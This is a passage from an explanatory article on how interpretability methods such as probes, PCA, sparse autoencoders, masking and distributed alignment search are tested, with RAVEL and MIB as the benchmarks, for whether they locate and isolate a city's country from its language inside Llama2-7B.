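# Testing whether interpretability methods can locate concepts such as country and language inside a language model

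## What it means to locate a concept inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Nobody decides where the network will store the fact that Paris is in France. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. Many of their results are claims that a particular part of the network's internal state holds a particular concept, such as "country".

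To monitor a model for a concept, edit a fact in it or steer its output from the inside, you have to know which part to watch or change. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that many current approaches to AI safety and robustness include this localisation step, and a mistake there affects everything that depends on it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama2-7B, the Meta model that *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used for its tests, splits "Paris" into more than one token, the last of which is "is". Llama2-7B turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

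In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both take their input from the vector by a linear projection and add their results back to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention also moves information between tokens by taking it from the residual stream at one position and adding it to the stream at another.

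The last token of a name is a sensible first place to look for attributes of the thing it names, because by then the model has processed the whole name. After only the first fragment of "Paris", the name could still turn out to be Parma. Everything the layers compute at the last token has to pass through the residual stream, so Huang and colleagues searched only the residual stream there, though they acknowledge that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

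### Why one number is rarely one concept

Country is very probably not represented by any single one of the 4,096 numbers, and part of the reason is geometrical. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, build the opposite rotation into all the matrices, and have the same model with entirely different numbers in its activations. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a small model with a random rotation. The model's error on test text changed by much less than it differs between two training runs with different random starts. Real training does leave some trace of the original coordinates. In a typical layer of their baseline model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which they provisionally attribute to the training algorithm. But extreme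 values don't show that a coordinate represents country.

The MLPs have internal units, called neurons, whose coordinates have a special status because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately. Even so, neurons that each correspond to a single concept seem rare in large language models. Geva and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to represent five input properties with two numbers. When all five properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was mostly absent, the network represented more than two, at angles to one another, with some interference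 between them. They call this superposition. Countries and languages look like good candidates for it, since any particular one, such as Japan or Japanese, is absent from most sentences.

A single neuron does sometimes correspond to one concept. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons tied to single entities, meaning named things such as people or cities. For 131 of 200 well-known entities, suppressing one neuron damaged the model's recall of facts about that entity and left other entities nearly untouched. They also replaced the entity's name in a question with a placeholder and switched on the entity's neuron there. A correct answer then appeared among the model's five likeliest next tokens in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent when they switched on another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the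 six other models they tried. These results concern whole entities, and a neuron that brings back everything about Paris doesn't help distinguish its country from its language.

### Features as directions and subspaces

If the original coordinates are the wrong ones, we can choose better ones. Mueller and colleagues first define a featurizer, a function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. It should be invertible, so that we can recover the original activation and pass it to the next layer. They then define a feature as the subset of the new coordinates that a method identifies as holding the concept.

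Suppose an activation had only two numbers, so that each city is a point on a plane, with Paris at (5, 10) and Tokyo at (−10, 5). We can draw a country axis through the origin in the direction (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees above the horizontal, and a language axis at right angles to it, in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Measured along these tilted axes, Paris has country 10 and language 5, while Tokyo has country −5 and language 10.

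We can give Paris the country value of Tokyo and keep its language by sliding its point along the country axis from 10 to −5, which moves it to (−7, 1). This changes both of the original numbers, although only one concept has changed. Replacing only the first original number with Tokyo's would have moved the point to (−10, 10), which is country −2 and language 14 on the tilted axes. Neither value matches Paris or Tokyo.

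The two axes may not meet at right angles. If they met at 60 degrees, a featurizer that can only rotate the page could not swap the country without mixing in some of the language. The drawing also gives country only one axis, which would have to place around two hundred countries in a single order. In practice a feature is usually a subspace, meaning several directions and every point that can be reached by combining them. The best method that Huang and colleagues tested did well with features about 4 per cent of the activation's size, or some 160 directions in Llama2-7B. Other concepts may need curved shapes. The days of the week, for example, tend to form a circle, as Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note in *MAxBench*.

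### Reading, causing and isolating

The statement "the model represents country here" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to produce evidence for one and then claim another.

Locating a concept such as country can mean showing that it can be read from the model's activations. A researcher collects activations for many cities, labels each with its country, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on cities that were not in its training data, the activations contain the information in some form. Huang and colleagues treat probing as a way to study correlation, and they note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures how much information the activation and the concept share. Researchers therefore mostly use linear probes, which show how easily the information can be extracted. But a city's country predicts its language so well that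 a probe for language could score highly on an activation that contained only the country. A successful probe also does not show whether the model uses the information.

Locating a concept can also mean finding a part of the model that affects its answer when changed. This is a stronger claim, but on its own it is easy to satisfy. If we replace the entire activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo, at a layer where the activation already identifies the city, the model may well place Paris in Japan. But it may also complete "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese". In that case, the experiment has located the city but has not separated its country from its language.

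Locating the concept of country inside a model means isolating a part that can be changed to alter Paris's country while leaving everything else about Paris as it was. A good probe or a large causal effect is not enough to show this. *Language Unalignability* (2026) introduces the term "representation–intervention gap" for a systematic mismatch between what a model demonstrably encodes and what a local intervention can change. The paper supplies only a first case study, so the evidence that the mismatch is systematic is still somewhat limited, but the distinction is sound and a test has to account for it.

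### Swapping one feature between Paris and Tokyo

The standard way to test for causal effect and isolation together is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It needs two inputs. The base input is the prompt the model has to complete, such as "Paris is in the country of". The source input supplies the new value and can be an ordinary sentence, such as "Tokyo is a large city". Given a featurizer and a proposed country feature, the procedure is as follows.

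1. Run the model on the source input. At the chosen layer, take the activation at the last token of "Tokyo", apply the featurizer and record the country coordinates.
2. Run the model on the base input up to the same layer, and apply the featurizer to the activation at the last token of "Paris".
3. Overwrite the country coordinates of Paris with those of Tokyo, and leave all the other coordinates alone.
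4. Undo the featurizer, put the altered activation back, let the remaining layers run, and see which token the model predicts.

When the featurizer is a rotation, steps 2 to 4 can be written as one equation: h_new = h_Paris + P(h_Tokyo − h_Paris). Here h is an activation, and P is the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the country subspace and discards the rest. With the numbers from the drawing, the equation again gives (−7, 1).

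The value comes from a real sentence for a reason. One could set the coordinates to zero or add noise, but most values that one might write into a network never occur in normal running, and a model that misbehaves on such a value has revealed little about what the feature does. An interchange intervention only uses values that the feature takes on some actual input. (The combination may still be new to the model, since no city has Tokyo's country and the rest of Paris.)

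A single answer of "Japan" is weak evidence, as the whole-activation swap showed, so the test repeats the same swap on prompts about other attributes of Paris.

| Base prompt | Answer without the swap | Correct answer with Tokyo's country value |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan |
| People in Paris speak | French | French |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe |

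If the model still answers "France" to the first prompt, the feature is missing some of the information the model uses to determine the country. If it answers "Japan" to the first and "Japanese" to the second, the feature contains other information besides the country. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reverses the roles. It describes a language feature for cities in Llama-3.1-8B, trained so that swapping it leaves the country, continent, time zone and coordinates unchanged.

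The answers in the right-hand column put a French-speaking Paris in both Japan and Europe because they follow from a hypothesis about the model, not from geography. In the version by Mueller and colleagues, a city's country, continent and language are separate variables, and the model outputs the value of whichever one the prompt asks for. Changing only the country variable would therefore change only the answer to the question about the country. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states what this means for scoring, which is that the swap should change nothing when the prompt asks about a different attribute.

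### Why country and language make a hard test

A city's country and its language are different concepts, but for most cities, knowing one is nearly enough to tell you the other. There are exceptions (Montreal shares a language with Paris, and São Paulo with Lisbon), but a method given mostly typical cities can do well on the country while also picking up the language. The pair is useful because the swap exposes this error, whereas a sloppy method could pass if the two concepts had little connection.

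Huang and colleagues found that country and language were among the hardest pairs of city attributes to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods they tried had trouble with these pairs, despite having different training objectives, whereas language and continent could be separated. The model may be responsible for this difficulty. Suppose that it stores only the country at the city's token and derives the language from it in a later layer. Swapping the country would then change the language too, and no method could isolate the country at that token. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that passes both halves of the test perfectly may not exist. The swap alone therefore can't show whether a failure to isolate a concept comes from a poor method or from a model in which the concepts are entangled.

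Researchers have built several benchmarks (shared datasets with fixed scoring rules) around these ideas. RAVEL (2024), by Huang and colleagues, tests whether swapping a method's feature for one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, changes that attribute and leaves the others alone. MIB (2025), by Mueller and colleagues, reuses RAVEL's country, continent and language attributes of cities as one of several tasks. It also has a second track for methods that find circuits, the components and connections that carry out a task. MAxBench (2026), by Appapogu and colleagues, tests how well methods locate whole categories such as "countries". It draws points from the region where a method locates the category, pushes the model's activations towards those points, and checks whether the resulting text stays on the category and covers its full range.

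## Choosing the concepts and writing the test pairs

Scoring a method takes thousands of pairs of inputs, because one swap between Paris and Tokyo is too little evidence. The tester also has to know beforehand what the model should answer after each swap. Meeting both requirements takes a list of cities with their attributes, prompts that get the model to state those attributes, and a rule that gives the right answer for any pair. RAVEL has all three, and MIB adapts them for its own test.

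### Entities and attributes

RAVEL covers five types of entity, each with its own attributes.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, gender, country of birth, year of birth, year of the award |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | past tense, singular form, pronunciation, definition |
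| Physical object | 563 | 60 | colour, texture, size, biological category |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | industry, duty, work location, gender bias |

Every city has a value for all six city attributes, so a tester can check both that a swap changes the country and that it leaves the other five unchanged. Huang and colleagues took their entity types from existing datasets and increased the number of entities at least tenfold, which provides enough cities to fit a method on some and test it on others.

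The chosen attributes relate to one another in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is a strong clue to its country, though not a conclusive one. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than either of these pairs, but their answers look alike because both are numbers. A method can therefore confuse concepts that go together in the world or concepts whose answers have the same form.

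The labels in such a list can also cause problems. RAVEL's city table gives Antalya three languages (Arabic, Kurdish and Turkish). If the scoring accepts any of them, a test that swaps in the country from Algiers will pass even if it wrongly changes the language to Arabic as well. The table has two cities called Alexandria, one in Egypt and one in Minnesota, and we can't tell from the name alone which one the model is representing. It also puts Amursk, at 137 degrees east, in Europe, presumably because it assigns all of Russia to one continent. In such cases, a city's country predicts its continent more reliably in the table than in reality.

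Spelling can also tie two attributes together. Most time zone names start with a continent, as "Europe/Paris" does, and Huang and colleagues mention this when they report that time zone and continent are entangled with most other attributes. If swapping the continent changes the start of a time zone from "Europe" to "Asia", the two concepts may overlap inside the model, or only in how people write time zones.

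### Prompts that ask and prompts that only mention

Each template has a gap for the city's name. Some templates are ordinary sentences, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Others imitate a record in JSON, a common format for structured data, because training data may contain facts about cities in this form. The record gives the city's name, and the model has to fill in the continent. Either kind can include a worked example, as in "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. Paris is in".

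The base input is always one of these attribute prompts, because the model has to give an answer the tester can check. The source input can be an attribute prompt about the same attribute or a different one. It can also be a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city without asking about any of its attributes.

The Wikipedia sentences are useful because a method fitted only on prompts that open with words like "city to country" might miss what the model computes about a city in ordinary text. Llama2-7B and similar models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Tokyo" contains information only from the text up to that point. In these prompts, the words before the city already determine what kind of answer must follow, so the model may start to prepare that answer at the city's last token, and the method might find the prepared answer instead.

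Each row of *mib ravel*, a set of test pairs on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, shows this arrangement. The dataset is a personal upload, so its rows may differ from MIB's official release. In one row, the base prompt is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Essen is in", with the label "Germany". Its three possible sources are a prompt about the country of Amravati (India), a prompt about the continent of Zarate (South America), and a fragment of Wikipedia text that mentions Catania. A country feature should work with all three.

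### Holding out cities or holding out wordings

A method fitted on every city could succeed by memorising them. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the data in two ways. In their Entity setting, they split the cities at random, with half for fitting, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, and use the same templates throughout. In their Context setting, they split the templates in the same proportions and use the same cities throughout.

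The linear probes trained on layer 7 of Llama2-7B show how much this choice matters. They identified both country and language almost perfectly when the templates were new but the cities had appeared in training. On new cities, accuracy was 78 per cent for country and 60 per cent for language. The gap was largest for the past tense of verbs, where accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero. This is unsurprising, since each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense and the probe had never been trained on the right label for a new verb. But it shows that a probe can score almost perfectly on new templates without having learned anything general.

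Neither setting combines a new city with a new wording. Because the split is random over cities, most countries in the test set also appear in the fitting data, through other cities. A good score in the Entity setting is therefore evidence that the feature works for another Japanese city, for example, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a country absent from the fitting data.

### Keeping the facts that the model knows

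If the model doesn't know which country a city is in, there may be no country information at the city's token to swap. Huang and colleagues therefore filter the data separately for each model. They run the model without any intervention, rank the cities by the model's accuracy across all templates and the templates by its accuracy across all cities, and keep the top of both lists. They count a latitude or longitude as correct if it is within two degrees.

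For Llama2-7B, this leaves 800 of the 3,552 cities and 90 of the 150 templates, and the model answers 97.1 per cent of the resulting prompts correctly. These cities and templates yield about 15,000 pairs of base and source inputs for testing in the Entity setting and 33,000 in the Context setting. Between 400 and 600 entities remain for each of the other four entity types, with accuracies from 94.3 to 96.4 per cent.

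Without a strict filter, a dataset can end up with wrong labels. Many labels in *mib ravel* look like a model's own answers. Arcata, a city in California, has "California" as its country. Jatai, a city in Brazil, has "Malaysia", probably because the model copied the prompt's worked example, Kuala Lumpur in Malaysia. When Jatai is the source for a country swap, the expected country for the base city is therefore Malaysia. But the activation at "Jatai" may have nothing to do with Malaysia, in which case even a perfect method would fail on this pair.

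Using a model's answers as labels is defensible because the aim is to explain the model. If it answers "California" for Arcata, that answer might well come from something it represents about Arcata. But testers should know that the variable called "country" then means whatever the model puts after "is in".

The filter also has drawbacks. It restricts the test to fewer than a quarter of the cities, the ones on which the model is most accurate. Huang and colleagues say that they want to understand why models succeed, and the restriction suits that purpose. But the filtered data can't show whether a feature found on these cities also controls the answer for a town on which the model is less reliable. Each model also gets its own selection of cities, so scores for two models come from somewhat different tests.

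The filter probably also removes many of the most useful cities. A model that mostly predicts a city's language from its country will do well on Angers, in France, and badly on Abohar, an Indian city whose language RAVEL lists as Punjabi. Abohar's lower average accuracy makes the filter more likely to remove it. The remaining cities would then have languages that are easier to predict from their countries, which makes country and language harder to tell apart. Huang and colleagues don't report the size of this effect, but it would be easy to measure by comparing how often a city's language is the most common one in its country before and after the filter.

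MIB's main comparisons use a coarser condition that applies to a whole task. They focus on combinations of model and task in which the model reaches at least 75 per cent accuracy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition on MIB that followed the same rule.

### A causal model that fixes the right answer

MIB takes three city attributes from RAVEL and states the expected answers for them as a causal model. A causal model is a small, explicit algorithm proposed as a description of how the language model reaches its answer.

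The causal model for this task has five variables. The city's name sets Country, Continent and Language separately, and the wording of the prompt sets Q, the queried attribute. The fifth variable, the output, takes the value of the attribute Q specifies.

Now suppose that the tester swaps the target attribute T from a source city into a base city. The causal model gives

- output = the source city's value of T, if Q = T;
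- output = the base city's value of Q, if Q is any other attribute.

Huang and colleagues use the same rule to label their pairs. Nobody has to decide case by case what a half-Swiss, half-Ivorian city would be like. With Aarau (Switzerland, German, Europe) as the base and Abidjan (Ivory Coast, French, Africa) as the source, the answers are these:

| Prompt about Aarau | Country swapped | Language swapped | Continent swapped |
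|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Ivory Coast | Switzerland | Switzerland |
| Language | German | French | German |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Africa |

Only one answer in each column differs from what the model should say about Aarau without a swap. If the three kinds of prompt were equally common, a useless method that changes nothing would therefore be right two thirds of the time. To prevent this, half the base prompts in MIB query the target attribute and half query the other two. Changing nothing then gives the right answer on half the pairs. So does replacing the entire city, if the two cities differ in all three attributes and the replacement takes full effect.

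According to Arad and colleagues, MIB's version of the task has 100,000 training examples, 16,000 validation examples and 1,000 test examples. MIB pairs the base and source inputs in advance so that everyone who submits a method uses the same pairs.

### Pairs that can separate country from language

A test pair can be labeled correctly and still be uninformative. For example, the source for Aarau, in Switzerland, might be Essen, in Germany. Both cities are German-speaking, so if a country swap also carries the language across, it replaces German with German, and the model's answer to "People in Aarau speak" stays correct. The method then gets credit for isolating the country, even though this pair could not have exposed a failure.

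Pairs of cities fall into four kinds for this purpose.

| Base city | Source city | What a country swap can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Aarau (Switzerland, German) | Abidjan (Ivory Coast, French) | whether the country changes, and whether the language comes with it |
| Aarau (Switzerland, German) | Essen (Germany, German) | only whether the country changes |
| Ahmedabad (India, Gujarati) | Amravati (India, Marathi) | only whether the language comes with it |
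| Angers (France, French) | Arras (France, French) | neither |

The two Indian cities are useful for testing a country feature even though the right answer to the country prompt is India before and after the swap. A feature that holds only the country has the same value for both cities, so swapping it should have no effect. If the swap changes the model's answer for Ahmedabad's language from Gujarati to Marathi, the feature also contains something about language.

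The score depends on the mix of these pairs, and random sampling may not give a good mix. The most frequent countries in RAVEL's city data include the United States and Australia, so a random draw will produce a fair number of pairs that differ in country but share English. Some pairs will also share a continent, since there are only six values. Two European cities can't be used to test whether swapping the country also changes the continent. A tester should count how many pairs differ in both the target attribute and the attribute that should stay fixed, and preferably report the results on those pairs separately.

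### Should the language stay the same when the country changes?

MIB's causal model assumes that the three attributes are independent, but a language model may derive the continent and the usual language from the country. In that case, changing Aarau's country to Ivory Coast should also change its continent to Africa and probably its language to French. A method that had found the model's real country variable would then be marked right on the country prompt and wrong on the other two.

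Researchers who edit facts in language models want this behaviour. If they edit a model to place Paris in Japan, it would be inconsistent for the model to still place Paris in Europe. Cohen and colleagues (2024) call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, accounts for which attributes entail others, and Huang and colleagues contrast this with their own focus on disentanglement. "Asia" would be a sensible answer about Paris after the edit, but RAVEL counts it as an error after a country swap.

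The two benchmarks have different purposes, which removes some of the conflict between them. An edit is supposed to teach the model a new fact, so its answers about anything that follows from that fact should change too. A swap in RAVEL tests how the model stores facts it has already learned, and in particular whether it stores country separately from a city's other attributes. Without some requirement that those other attributes stay the same, a method that replaced the whole city would appear to have located the country.

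It also helps that a model can't derive every city's language from its country. If a model correctly answers Gujarati for Ahmedabad and Marathi for Amravati, it must have some language information specific to each city. This doesn't prove that the model stores language separately from country, because it could store the country together with a correction for cities that depart from the country's usual language. Swapping the country would then change the language the model gives for a typical city such as Angers, but not for Ahmedabad.

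For continent, the evidence favours the demand for isolation. Continent is the attribute that country strictly entails, so one might expect it to be the hardest to hold fixed. Huang and colleagues did find that when they trained a method only to change its target, swapping any city attribute also changed the continent and the time zone. But these side effects became small when they also trained the method to leave the other attributes alone. Llama2-7B apparently doesn't have to recompute the continent whenever the country changes. (One could object that such training might find an artificial direction that changes the country and cancels the knock-on effects, which is a reason to check high scores for artefacts.)

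Country and language stayed entangled even with the extra training, and so did latitude and longitude, the least correlated of Huang and colleagues' example pairs. How strongly two attributes correlate in the world is evidently a poor guide to how hard they are to separate inside the model. The correlation between country and language is therefore not enough to excuse a failure to separate them.

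There is still a serious case against demanding full isolation. Huang and colleagues concede that it may be impossible, and they describe the side effects between country and language as "seemingly unavoidable". They answer that, among methods faithful to the model, one can still prefer those that separate concepts more, and that a pair that is hard to separate reveals something about how the model organises its knowledge.

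That is a reasonable defence of using the test to rank methods on the same model. It's less convincing as a defence of reading the score on an absolute scale, because nobody knows the highest achievable score for country and language in Llama2-7B. The ranking also depends on the methods being faithful. A method that separates the attributes more than the model does should not rank first, and the swap results alone can't rule this out. Ruling it out requires a model in which the researcher knows or controls the relation between the concepts.

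Well-chosen pairs can at least narrow down what has gone wrong. When swapping in the country feature from Abidjan changes the model's answer for Aarau's language to French, the feature may have carried Abidjan's language, or it may have carried only the country, from which a later layer derived French. This pair can't distinguish the two explanations, because French is what one would guess for a city in Ivory Coast.

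A source city with an unexpected language avoids this. Suppose the base is Angers, the source is Ahmedabad, and the model correctly gives Gujarati as the language spoken in Ahmedabad. After a country swap, the model should still answer "French" to the language prompt about Angers if the feature is isolated. "Gujarati" would suggest that the feature contains Ahmedabad's language. "Hindi" would suggest that the model derived the language from the new country, so the method may have found the country variable. RAVEL's rule counts both answers as wrong, so a tester who wants to tell them apart has to record what the model said.

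## Choosing where to look and fitting a method

Anyone fitting a method has to choose the layer and token at which to swap, how to rewrite the activation there in new coordinates, and which of those coordinates to keep as the feature for, say, country. The files submitted to MIB's competition on locating concepts reflect these choices. According to Arad and colleagues, each entry must contain a trained featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the new coordinates that hold the concept. Entrants who want to intervene at different tokens in different prompts also supply a script that picks the tokens.

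### The layer and the token

Huang and colleagues always swap at the last token of the city's name, where the model has probably gathered what it knows about the city. The layer still has to be chosen, and their results for country in Llama2-7B show how much that choice matters. They used multi-task DAS, explained below, and measured two scores. The Cause score is how often the swap changes the country to the source city's. The Iso score is how often the swap leaves the answers about other attributes unchanged.

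In the early layers, the Cause score was low because the features didn't work for cities outside the fitting data. Cause was fairly high from layer 8, but the Iso score at that layer was only about 0.5, so about half of the answers about other attributes were wrong after the swap. Iso had risen to about 0.8 by layer 16, where the average of the two scores was highest.

Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the model disentangles a city's attributes layer by layer. That seems plausible, since an activation at layer 8 may do little more than identify the city, in which case the only way to change the country is to replace the city with another one.

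However, part of the rise could occur because attention copies information from the city's token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. If it has copied the language by layer 12, a swap at layer 16 is too late to change the answer about language, whatever the feature contains. After the last layer, no swap at the city's token can change any answer, so the Iso score would be perfect and the Cause score would be zero. A tester should therefore choose a layer that does well on both scores. The choice should be based on the tuning data, because picking the best of 32 layers on the test pairs inflates the result.

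The best layer also depends on the model and the type of entity. Huang and colleagues chose layer 16 for cities but layer 7 for the other four entity types. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the peak for cities at around layer 15 of Llama3-8B.

A search limited to one token can miss information stored at other tokens. "Los Angeles" is recognisable before its last token, so the model may already have some information about the country at an earlier one. If later layers read from both tokens, swapping only the last one leaves information about the old country at the earlier one, and the Cause score is low even for a perfect feature.

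Mueller and colleagues try two positions at every layer, the last token of the city and the last token of the prompt. The model produces its answer at the second position, but the representation there probably encodes the answer to the prompt's question, which need not be the country. If the source prompt asks for the continent of Zarate, the representation at its last token may encode "South America" and nothing about Argentina.

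### Coordinates fitted without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses new coordinates based only on how the activations vary. It finds the direction along which the activations for many cities vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those already found, until there are as many directions as original numbers. The result is a rotation, so one can undo it exactly. Before applying PCA, Huang and colleagues rescale each of the 4,096 numbers to have the same average and spread, and they reverse the rescaling after the swap.

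The procedure above doesn't involve countries, so Huang and colleagues find the components that hold the country by training a linear classifier to predict the country from the component values. The training includes an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss and so pushes most weights to zero. The components whose weights stay above a threshold become the country feature.

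At every penalty strength tested, the classifier mostly kept the first few components or the first few hundred, in order. For most attributes, the largest feature scored best. This is roughly what one would expect if the amount of variation has little to do with what separates one attribute from another. The direction that best separates Asian cities from European ones, for example, may well mix continent, language and time zone.

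A sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't restricted to directions at right angles, or to as many directions as the activation has numbers. The one that Huang and colleagues trained rewrites an activation h as 16,384 features and then rebuilds it:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, the W's are matrices, and the b's are vectors of constants. Training minimises the distance between h and the rebuilt ĥ, plus the sum of the feature values. The second term keeps most features at zero for any given input. If the model stores many rarely used concepts in superposition, individual features might then correspond to single concepts, such as being in Japan. For cities, Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention a city in the fitting set. The autoencoder doesn't use the cities' attributes, so they again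 used a classifier with an L1 penalty to pick out the features for country.

The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, so the swap is inexact. Encoding and decoding the activation for Paris alters it even if no feature is changed, and the model may then get an answer wrong for reasons unrelated to the country. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger this reconstruction error is, the less faithful the method is to the model.

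Mueller and colleagues deal with the problem by adding the base input's reconstruction error back after the swap. With the decoder above, the new activation is then

h_new = h_base + W₂(f_new − f_base),

where f_new is the base city's list of features after the swap. Swapping nothing now changes nothing. But whatever the autoencoder failed to capture about Paris, perhaps including some of its country, stays where it is, and no choice of features can replace it.

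MIB and RAVEL also select features differently. MIB uses autoencoders published by other groups for Gemma and Llama models, and it selects both autoencoder features and principal components with a mask trained on the results of swaps. RAVEL selects features with a classifier, so its PCA and autoencoder methods are fitted without checking whether a swap works. If an autoencoder does badly in RAVEL, the classifier may have picked the wrong features from a good set, so MIB is a fairer test of the coordinates themselves.

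### Readable is not the same as causal

The same objection applies with more force to methods built entirely on probes. Huang and colleagues test one called the relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP), which looks for the directions whose removal makes the country unreadable. It trains two things against each other:

min over θ, max over W: the sum over all cities of CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, country)

The rows of W are k perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying h by WᵀW keeps only the part of h in the subspace they span, and multiplying by I − WᵀW, where I is the identity matrix, removes that part. The linear classifier θ predicts the country from what remains. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and W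 to raise it. If this works, the subspace contains all the information about the country that a linear classifier could use, and it becomes the country feature.

RLAP needs only a label for each city. It never runs the rest of the language model during fitting, so, like any probe, it can't show whether later layers use the information.

Suppose the activation has a third number that always equals the city's country value but that no later layer uses. A probe could predict the country perfectly from that number alone, yet swapping the number between Paris and Tokyo would not change the model's output.

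The layer-7 probes from Huang and colleagues, which did much better on new templates than on new cities, cover all six city attributes.

| Attribute | Accuracy on new templates | Accuracy on unseen cities |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Country | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Time zone | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Language | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Latitude | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Longitude | 1.00 | 0.13 |

High probe accuracy, even on unseen cities, isn't evidence of a causal role. The continent probe was by far the most accurate, yet when Huang and colleagues swapped the continent subspace found by RLAP, the model gave the source city's continent only 21 per cent of the time. The figure was 86 per cent with a subspace found by DAS, which trains on swaps. So continent information at that token does affect the model's answers, but RLAP's subspace missed most of it.

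The comparison is a little rough, since the probes were at layer 7 and the swaps at layer 16. Huang and colleagues also chose the size of each subspace based on the average of Cause and Iso, and a larger one might have changed more answers. Still, the result could have a simple explanation. After RLAP removes everything a linear classifier can use to identify the continent, the remainder may still identify the city as Paris. Later layers can compute the continent from that because they aren't linear.

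### Training on the swap itself

The remaining methods run the swap during fitting and adjust the feature according to what the language model then answers. They need pairs of inputs with the correct answer after the swap, which the causal model supplies. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual supervision.

Differential binary masking keeps the original coordinates of the activation and learns which of them to swap. Each of the 4,096 coordinates gets an adjustable number m. A sigmoid function turns m/T into a value s between 0 and 1, and the new activation is a blend:

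h_new = (1 − s) × h_base + s × h_source, separately for each coordinate.

For a country feature, the loss is the cross-entropy of the model's answer against the source city's country, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. At first s can take values between 0 and 1, so small changes in m have small effects that training can follow. The temperature T then falls, from 0.01 to 0.0000001 in RAVEL, which pushes every s towards 0 or 1 until each coordinate is either in the feature or out of it.

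Masking is simple and exactly reversible, but it can only select from the model's existing coordinates. If country lies along a tilted axis, as in the drawing with Paris at (5, 10) and Tokyo at (−10, 5), no mask can isolate it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the tilted axes. It fits a matrix W with the same form as the one in RLAP, k directions at right angles, and swaps the part of the activation that lies in their subspace:

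h_new = (I − WᵀW)h_base + WᵀWh_source

This is the earlier swap equation rearranged, with WᵀW as P: the base activation without its country part, plus the country part of the source. In the two-dimensional drawing, the country axis gives W a single row, (0.8, 0.6). Then WᵀW has the rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and I − WᵀW has the rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). The calculation for Paris and Tokyo is:

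- Paris without its country part: (0.36 × 5 − 0.48 × 10, −0.48 × 5 + 0.64 × 10) = (−3, 4)
- Tokyo's country part: (0.64 × (−10) + 0.48 × 5, 0.48 × (−10) + 0.36 × 5) = (−4, −3)
- The sum: (−7, 1)

This is the point we found earlier by moving Paris along the country axis. It has Tokyo's country value, −5, and Paris's language value, 5.

Nobody knows W beforehand, so DAS starts from random directions. It performs the swap on a batch of training pairs and runs the language model's remaining layers. It then computes the cross-entropy of each answer against the correct one, so a low probability for "Japan" after a country swap from Tokyo to Paris gives a high loss. DAS backpropagates the loss through those layers to calculate how a small turn of each direction would change it, and turns the directions to reduce it. The language model's weights stay fixed.

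The original DAS learned a complete rotation of the activation space, which takes 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. RAVEL and MIB learn only the k directions that make up the feature, which takes about half a million numbers when k is 128.

### Adding a loss for the other attributes

DAS as described trains only on prompts about the target attribute, which leaves W underdetermined. In the Paris and Tokyo example, if W is (0.95, 0.32), the direction of the line between the two points, the swap moves Paris to (−10, 5), where Tokyo is. Its country value is −5, as before, so a prompt about the country gives the same loss. But its language value is now 10, so the swap has also changed its language to Japanese.

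Training on many pairs narrows this down, because the line from Paris to Tokyo points in a different direction from the line from Paris to Lima. It doesn't remove the problem, because the language usually changes with the country in the training data, and training doesn't penalize a direction that mixes the two when every prompt is about the country.

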